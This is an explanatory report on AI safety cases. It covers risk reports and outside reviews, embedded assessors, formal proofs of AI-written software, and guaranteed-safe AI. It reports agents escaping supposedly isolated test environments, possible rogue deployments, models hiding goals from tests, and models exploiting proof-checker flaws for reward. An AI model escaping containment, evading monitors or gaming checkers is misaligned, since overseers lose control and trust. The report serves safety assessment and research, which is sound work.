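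A real alert in September took longer to handle. Monitors flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. An automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts would not have helped, because somebody had acknowledged this one. A stricter rule would pause the work until a reviewer cleared it, but it would also cause many needless stops.

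### What Anthropic claims in its risk reports

In its first risk report, a 2025 pilot, Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident both that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that the model lacked the skill to carry out complex sabotage without getting caught.

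Either reason would be enough if it were true, so the argument fails only if both are wrong. If "moderately confident" means 80% and the two reasons are independent, there is a 4% chance of that. This is too high for "very low", but Anthropic also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one. It is also doubtful that the reasons are independent, because a model skilled enough to sabotage its developer's work in secret might also be skilled enough to hide its goals and skills from tests.

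The reports of 2026 cover more risks. One section of the February report is about AI automating research and development, which could make progress in a dangerous field too fast for anyone to control. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models for catastrophic risks, reviewed that section. The argument has roughly this form:

The top-level claim is that there is a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

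> Sub-claim: none of these models can automate research in a key field.

> Unstated step: research that AI only partly automates does not add much to this risk.

> Evidence: internal tests of research skill, internal monitoring for signs of faster research, and a survey of staff who use the model.

METR objected to the unstated step, because AI could speed up research a great deal before it automates all of it. It also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

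One answer can substantially change the result of a small survey. Suppose none of the 20 staff surveyed says that the model can replace a researcher. If all 20 answered and they are a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who would say it can is 14%. If one of the 20 didn't answer but would have said it can, the bound is 22%. Neither figure measures the model's ability directly, since most staff could be wrong about it.

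METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, which consisted of METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The rating was therefore probably right even though the report did not adequately support it. Judging the safety case only by whether its conclusion held up would have missed this flaw, as people did with the Nimrod after it had flown for 30 years.

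### An estimate just below two

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August, and METR reviewed two of its sections under very different conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

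METR had much more information for the section on automated research. Its assessors worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, for about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees would. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They read both the public and private versions of the risk report, which differed on an important point.

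In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's private estimate was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

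In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk.

A statement such as "not yet by a factor of 2" can mislead even if it is defensible as a best guess. METR later estimated the speed-up from an index of benchmark scores as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 estimate was about as uncertain, the chance that the true figure was above 2 was a little under one half. A bounded claim would have made this obvious, because it has to include the confidence level. It would not have been reassuring, however, because Anthropic would have needed a much lower estimate or much better data to be 95% confident of staying below the threshold.

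METR's interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty either. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The uncertainty about the method is about as large as the statistical uncertainty, which is common when the quantity in a claim has no agreed definition. METR therefore settled on "around twice", and wrote that it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

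### Redacted evidence

The full assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR could share those conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted the evidence, which it said was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

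Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss, because if the danger is that AI research moves too fast, publishing what speeds it up could add to the danger. But redactions also protect trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none. He also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. Brinsa complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence for it.

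Readers of the safety argument cannot see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. They have some reason to, since METR had just contradicted Anthropic on an important point. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently, and outsiders cannot check whether METR's interpretation is right.

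The October review drew on a single document and needed no redactions. With more access, METR had better evidence but could publish a smaller share of what it knew.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Access of this kind is becoming more common. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access for safety evaluations, about two weeks before the company published its guidelines. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms cover a secure on-site workplace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

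The argument for having assessors inside a company is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, as on the model. An outsider who gets a finished model and a few days to test it can't examine those procedures or the earlier internal use.

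METR had already spent part of the spring studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR's wider access let it draw a conclusion about all four companies, which no company could have done by testing only its own released model.

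The OpenAI pilot is narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months, with defined limits on access, looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the company's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work that will examine only how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the pilot.

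OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which may matter more than the length of Apollo's stay. A clean result means much less if the team saw a tenth of the training runs than if it saw them all, and readers can account for the difference only if the team is allowed to tell them.

### When isolation is an assumption

In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments that the companies had believed were isolated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* and the companies' own disclosures. This matters beyond those tests because many safety claims depend on the environment. The debate sketch, for example, assumes a datacentre with no outside connection.

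A conditional claim bounds only one part of the total risk:

> P(harm) = P(harm | isolated) × P(isolated) + P(harm | not isolated) × P(not isolated)

Suppose a developer shows that an isolated agent causes serious harm in at most one run in 100,000, but that isolation fails in one run in 1,000 and one failure in ten leads to serious harm. The total risk is then about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the claimed figure. Making the isolated agent ten times safer only reduces the total to about 10 in 100,000, because nearly all the risk comes from isolation failures, which the claim leaves out.

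Other safety cases also depend on conditions, but the system usually can't affect them. A robotaxi can't control the weather, and an aircraft's neural network can't change which inputs its proof covers. An agent that is good at attacking computers, however, can attack the test environment meant to contain it. The more capable the agent is, the less likely the environment is to contain it, so a claim that was true of last year's model may be false for this year's even if the environment hasn't changed.

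Safeguards also become harder to count as separate layers, because their failures can be linked. An agent that tries to break out is usually already misaligned in some way, and it may also try to avoid the monitors. If alignment, isolation and monitoring each failed in one run in 100, an assessor could multiply the three rates and conclude that all three would fail together in one run in a million. That calculation assumes the failures are independent, so it leaves out the misaligned agent that the other layers are meant to stop.

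Test results also need to be rechecked if the agent could reach outside systems. Its score may include help it found there, and records of its behavior "in isolation" don't show how it behaves when isolated.

The obvious fix is to treat isolation as a claim that needs its own evidence. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually attack the research environment. If every attempt fails, the zero-failure bound limits the probability that an attack succeeds, but only for attacks by those models. A model in training may become stronger than the models that tested its environment, and it may get far more than one attempt. These are reasons to repeat the test as training proceeds and to keep monitoring in case isolation fails.

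### Greenblatt's doubts

Some people who want AI companies to be careful doubt that safety cases are the way to achieve this. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, set out the best-known version of this view in early 2025. It concerns high-assurance safety cases, which Greenblatt defines as thorough, auditable arguments that a company's AI systems will almost certainly not cause an existential catastrophe. The rough standard is a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

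Greenblatt thought it less than 20% likely that leading companies would make such a safety case if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms the best human experts. One obstacle is showing that even the most capable states could not steal the model. Another is scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. If all the evidence about scheming looked favourable, which Greenblatt thought about 15% likely, the chance of scheming might fall to around 3%. Lowering it to 0.25% would require a further 12-fold reduction. Greenblatt thought it about 40% likely that safeguards a company could practically adopt would not provide even a 10-fold reduction.

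A company may be safe without being able to show it. Greenblatt distinguishes an 80% chance that a model isn't scheming from an 80% chance of being in a position to know that it isn't. A safety case requires that knowledge in a form others can audit.

Greenblatt's optimistic estimate was that earlier AI systems might add about six years' worth of safety research before the critical point. But about five of those years would come from systems capable enough to need strong safety cases themselves, since someone would have to show that they weren't sabotaging the research.

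Greenblatt also expected companies to go ahead without a safety case. Meeting the standard might take a pause of many years, and a company that paused that long would fall behind the frontier. Greenblatt would not want a relatively responsible company to pause alone, because it could do more to reduce the risk from its rivals by staying in the lead. If a failed safety case wouldn't change the decision, there is little point in designing tests for it, and researchers would do better to look for evidence of danger clear enough to convince people.

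Greenblatt has since argued that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, partly because staff whose job is to argue that the risk is low may come to believe it. This is Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, applied to a company whose own judgement may be the main safeguard. Staff writing a risk report can conclude that the risk is high and still have done their job.

However, a document's title does little to protect its writers' judgement. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but METR still found that one rested on weak evidence and that another took the more comfortable of two positions. A required dissent, an independent reviewer and the right to publish disagreement probably help more.

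Events have partly tested the prediction about pauses. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. These expensive pauses show that a company will stop for a known problem, but they lasted weeks, and Greenblatt's argument is about pauses lasting years.

Written commitments to stop have also proved hard to apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In July, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed that point. In August, OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached the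 level for cyberattacks, paused many Astra workloads and continued those that met its new security rules. Whether this met the commitment depends on what counts as "specified". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a simpler complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so.

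Greenblatt accepts that a safety case for a 5% risk is more feasible than one for a 0.25% risk. A company that published such a case would at least tell the public how much risk it was accepting on everyone's behalf.

### Is there anything to audit yet?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that talk of verifying safety cases is premature because the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra adds that most of companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

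Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking claims and more effort producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them, as scientists do. Cotra also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, so detailed ones would help them copy what works. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could contribute. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one.

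METR's assessment of Anthropic came out six weeks later. It partly supports Cotra's argument, because redactions prevented the transparency Cotra asks for, even in the kind of investigation the argument recommends. It also complicates the argument, because one of Anthropic's claims was specific enough to audit. The claim was "not yet by a factor of 2", and METR could compare that number with the company's own indicators. A claim of "very low" risk cannot be checked this way because it includes no number. Cotra went further, and concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

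An immature science is therefore a reason to write narrower claims rather than none. An auditor could check this week that "the monitor covers every run in which an agent uses tools", but could not check that "the risk of losing control is very low" until the research is done. Investigators could use a safety case that shows how the broad claim depends on narrow ones to see where evidence is missing, provided that its authors leave the gaps visible.

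### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

European law already calls for a justification of this sort. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must define tiers of "systemic" risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the Code, as quoted in METR's comparison of company policies, the tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached.

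Before putting such a model on the market, the developer has to send a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders had any say.

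These requirements come close to a safety case, with a top-level claim, an argument and something like an expiry date. The second requirement would have been useful in 2026, because a developer whose argument depended on isolation would have had to name a breach as a condition under which the argument no longer holds. But the Code sets no maximum probability of harm, so each developer proposes its own standard of acceptable risk and the AI Office must judge whether it is good enough. The public may see only a summary.

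The duty also depends on which models a developer's process covers. OpenAI's governance framework, written to meet both the EU rules and a similar Californian law, applies to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get around oversight. OpenAI's September guidelines apply earlier, while models are still in training.

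## Machine-checked proofs of software written by AI

A claim such as "very low risk" is too vague to prove. Formal proof has worked best on ordinary software, where claims can be much more exact. Until recently, such proofs took experts years, so very few programs had them. AI systems can now write them in weeks, sometimes for software they also wrote.

### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and stops programs from interfering with each other. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved its functional correctness, meaning that its C code always follows an abstract specification. For each request that a program can make of the kernel, the specification describes which results are allowed. The proof covers every request in every state the kernel can reach. It therefore rules out whole classes of bugs, such as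 buffer overflows, in which code writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. Later proofs showed that the specification implies security properties, for example that a program can't change data it has no permission to change.

Every proof about a real machine has a trusted base, which is everything that has to be right for the proof to apply but that the proof doesn't establish. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists most of the kernel's trusted base:

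| Part | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Hardware | It works as the mathematical model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM chips | It is correct; people have reviewed it by hand |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | It starts the kernel in the right state |
| Devices that access memory directly | There are none, or they don't overwrite the kernel |
| Proof checker | It checks this proof correctly |
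| Specification | It captures what users expect of the kernel |

In 2009, the seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, because Klein and colleagues proved facts about C code, which a compiler then had to translate for the chip. For some types of chip, automatic tools now prove that the translated code matches the C, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result. These tools can't remove the assumptions about hardware. For example, the proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long the kernel takes to respond. seL4's developers consider such assumptions much more likely to cause problems than the proof checker.

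The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The verification took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). About 11 of those went into the proof specific to seL4 (Lin 2026, *Paper Notes*), and the rest went mostly into reusable tools. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

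### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of the library.

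Anyone who writes a fuzz test has already half-written a specification, because the point of the test is that no input should crash the program. The project used this as follows:

1. Compile the library and the fuzz test into machine code for RISC-V, an open chip design that is easier to model than most.
2. Convert the test into an exact statement about that machine code, covering every input up to a set size.
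3. Have Claude write a proof of the statement for Rocq, a program that checks proofs.
4. Accept the proof only if the small core of Rocq confirms every step.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Where a program needed a fix, the proof covers only the repaired version, so users still running the old one get no guarantee.

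The proofs total about 180 million lines, which would take about 18,000 person-years at the seL4 project's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year. This exaggerates the work saved, because proving that a program doesn't crash is much easier than proving that it does everything right, and a machine may use many more lines than an expert would. It is still a large change from an early version of Claude Code, which could complete many proof steps by itself but needed an expert as its "project manager", according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*.

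Language models suit the task of writing machine-checked proofs because their mistakes do little damage. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that if a model invents a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A safety case in ordinary prose has no such checker, so a reviewer has to notice the false step.

### A universal guarantee with an edge

For each entry point, the proved statement has this form:

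> For every input x smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally on x, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

The proof covers every input under 64 MB, including any that an attacker constructs. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. A billion random tests without a crash would put an upper bound on the crash rate only for inputs drawn in the same way.

A 65 MB file is outside the guarantee, and a few lines of code can check a file's size and reject it if it is too large. The limits of a learned system's operating context are usually much harder to enforce. For the network that reads speed-limit signs, no short program can reliably detect whether the lens is clean.

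The guarantee is also limited to single-threaded programs that contain all the library code they need and use a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. Most servers have x86 chips, and the same library compiled for x86 is different machine code that needs its own proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program of this kind on x86, which is notably harder to model than RISC-V. The guarantee also excludes any part of a library that the fuzz test never calls.

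The property is weak, since an image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. Anthropic and Theorem went further for a few programs. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python.

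Proof alone can't show that this description matches Python as people use it, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases. The universal guarantee about the interpreter therefore rests partly on a statistical test of its specification, and the random programs in that test may not resemble the ones people write.

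### How verified software fails

The best evidence on what goes wrong comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, and the researchers still found 16 bugs:

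| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specification and test cases | 2 | The specification allowed the system to carry out one request twice |

The proof of Chapar's algorithm was correct, but it assumed that the network delivers each message exactly once. The real code sent messages by UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite a newer one, and a user could see a reply without the message it answered.

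Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching three verified research prototypes for bugs and found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, whereas mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. The faulty interface code was usually only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of a trusted base that also includes the operating system, so it is a good place to concentrate testing. The researchers built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Three prototypes are too few to estimate how often other verified systems fail.

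A 2026 case shows a similar gap between what was verified and what readers might assume. SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that the program ran correctly. Its developer, Succinct Labs, had announced a project to verify all of the system's core components. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

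This kind of confusion is why Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Other researchers reviewed seL4 and built on it for years, which gave outsiders some reason to trust that its specification wasn't trivial. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, and worries that most of it will never get that scrutiny.

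### Specifications become the bottleneck

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about the code that implements Signal's encrypted messaging protocol. One proved property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the chip. A computer checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. But the trusted lines are about three times as long as seL4's C code, and an error in them could make the proofs irrelevant to the real software.

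In mathematics, the length of a proof now matters little when the statement is clear. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked, 13-million-line proof of it, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

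Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult work has moved to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. This becomes riskier when one AI system writes everything. The blogger kirancodes recounts how ten agents, working by themselves, built a version of zlib called lean-zip and proved it correct. If agents like these can also choose what to prove, they may settle on a statement that is easy to prove but leaves out what users care about, and the checker would still accept the proof.

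An AI system could also look for a flaw in the checker. seL4's developers could reasonably treat that risk as negligible when people wrote the proofs. But training that rewards a model for accepted proofs can also reward it for exploiting such a flaw, and the model can make far more attempts than a person could. Keles reports that people now discuss this possibility when a new proof appears in Lean, a proof language similar to Rocq, and that an extra validation tool is becoming standard.

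### Code around a model

Most AI products contain a lot of ordinary code, and proofs that take less effort to produce can make that code more reliable. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a Claude model write a formal description of the toolkit that developers use to build agents with Claude. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the result, but note that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the start-up SF-Tensor is working on proofs about the programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Such proofs could help close the gap between the network a verifier analyses and the one a chip runs.

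Developers can also prove limits on what a model is able to do. Suppose an agent can request payments, and a separate program decides whether to make them. A proof about that program could establish:

> For every output y of the model, the program makes a payment only if the amount is at most $100.

The proof covers every possible output, so it does not depend on the model's weights, its aims or whether it can recognize a test. It would hold even for a model that was trying to steal. But the model could still request a hundred payments of $90, unless the specification also limits the total. It could also send a permitted payment to the wrong person, since the right recipient depends on what the user wanted.

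Proofs could similarly strengthen isolation. If the agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 had been running on a kernel with proofs like seL4's, the proofs would have ruled out some escape routes, however skilled the agents were. The agents could still have escaped through faulty hardware, a badly configured network connection or a person who acted on misleading output. A capable agent would also have good reason to look for weaknesses in the trusted base.

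Proofs can also protect the software that AI-assisted attackers target. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* recommends concentrating on the systems people depend on, such as banking and energy. It presents this as a response to short-term cyber risk, not a solution to AI safety in general.

Proving that the model itself behaves well is a different problem, because nobody has a formal specification of honesty or good intentions. A proof that a chip multiplies a network's weights correctly would still hold if the model lied. Some researchers hope to extend proof to what an AI system does in the world, but they would first need to describe both the world and the harm to avoid mathematically.

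## The proposal to prove AI systems safe relative to a model of the world

The proofs about ACAS Xu do not show that the aircraft avoid each other, which would require a mathematical description of how aircraft move. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that advanced AI systems in general are safe, relative to a mathematical description of the world they act in. Its 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped to create Reluplex.

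Under the proposal, an AI system's output reaches the outside world only after a check that has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

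Nobody has to understand the AI system itself, which can be a huge neural network. Developers can also require the system to supply a proof with its output. The verifier then only has to check that proof, and doesn't need a general method for judging every possible program, since no such method can exist.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that modelling the world may be easier than understanding the neural network. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and a model of a power grid may likewise be simpler than the neural network that controls it. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between fields.

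### A battery on a power grid

An example with invented numbers shows how the components work together. A European power grid runs at about 50 hertz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, and a large deviation can cause a blackout. Suppose a neural network reads the frequency every second and sets the output of a battery that can supply or absorb up to 60 megawatts.

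Let f be the frequency now, f′ the frequency a second later, b the battery's output, and d the shortfall left by the rest of the grid, both in megawatts. The world model is

> f′ = f + k(b − d), where −40 ≤ d ≤ 40 and 0.001 ≤ k ≤ 0.002

The number k is how far one megawatt of imbalance moves the frequency in a second. It varies with how many heavy generators are spinning. The specification is

> If f is between 49.5 and 50.5 now, it stays in that range for the next hour.

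The verifier starts with a tool like Reluplex, which proves two properties of the network: the battery supplies at least 40 megawatts whenever f is 49.8 or lower, and absorbs at least 40 whenever f is 50.2 or higher. There are then three cases:

- f is between 49.8 and 50.2. The imbalance is at most 60 + 40 = 100 megawatts, so the frequency moves by at most 0.2 and stays between 49.6 and 50.4.
- f is between 49.5 and 49.8. The battery supplies at least as much as the shortfall, so the frequency can't fall. It rises by at most 0.2, to no more than 50.0.
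- f is between 50.2 and 50.5. By the same reasoning, the frequency can't rise, and it falls to no less than 50.0.

A frequency inside the safe range is therefore still inside it a second later, and repeating the argument covers the whole hour.

A real grid has thousands of variables, so nobody could work through the cases by hand. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a research plan by another co-author, proposes using AI to search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One type is a barrier function, which is positive in every unsafe state and can never go from zero or below to positive. In the battery example, (f − 50)² − 0.25 is a barrier function. For a complicated system, developers could train a neural network to act as the barrier function and have a small, trusted program check it.

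### Accurate without being exact

The grid model gives only a range for the shortfall, and the proof covers every value in that range, in any order. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If k is really 0.0013 and the shortfall this second is 12 megawatts, the proof already covers that combination. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model whose only claim is that a temperature will stay below 50. That claim can be accurate without being exact, which is enough for a guarantee.

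The disadvantage is that the verifier may reject a safe controller. Suppose cautious engineers raise the largest shortfall in the model from 40 to 70 megawatts. At 49.5 hertz, a battery limited to 60 megawatts can't stop the frequency from falling to 49.48, so the proof fails. In reality, a 70-megawatt shortfall might never last long enough to bring the frequency down to 49.5, but the model allows it to last the whole hour.

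Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. A verifier could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body. It would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that a full screening system is beyond current capabilities.

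### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
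| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking its terms to the world | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed: the specification covers all possible worlds | Written by AI in parts that people audit | Same, using the system's internal states |
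| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive safety | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | Same, with a known limit on what is left unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the failure probability |
| 10 | – | – | Same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The battery example has a level 10 verifier, but its world model and specification are only at level 3, assuming that experts have audited the model. A high level for one component can't make up for a low level in another. For example, if the specification is "don't say anything harmful" and a black-box AI interprets it, even a perfect proof only establishes that this AI would judge the system's output harmless.

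### Three kinds of guarantee

One critic, Andrew Dickson, objects that supporters of the approach promise failure rates of zero for AI systems in the physical world, when engineers can only estimate such rates. Ammann replies that this is a false choice, and distinguishes three kinds of guarantee:

- A yes-or-no proof establishes that a statement is true in the model, for example that the frequency never leaves the safe range.
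- A sound bound establishes that a probability is no higher than some number, for example that the chance of leaving the range within an hour is at most 1%.
- A proof of convergence establishes that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran for long enough. The current figure is only an estimate, and may be far too low if the calculation hasn't yet come across an important kind of failure.

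The battery proof gives a yes-or-no answer only because the model rules out shortfalls above 40 megawatts. Suppose the grid's records justify a weaker assumption, that the chance of a shortfall or surplus outside the range is at most one in a million in any second. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this situation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

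> (1 − ε)ⁿ

For 3,600 seconds the formula gives 99.64%, so the chance of leaving the safe range within an hour is at most 0.36%. For a year, or 31.5 million seconds, it gives a figure close to zero, which provides no useful guarantee.

The proof can't improve on ε, which has to come from evidence. By the rule of three, supporting an ε of one in a million with 95% confidence takes three million seconds of records without an exception, or about 35 days. It could take much longer, because neighbouring seconds are not independent tests.

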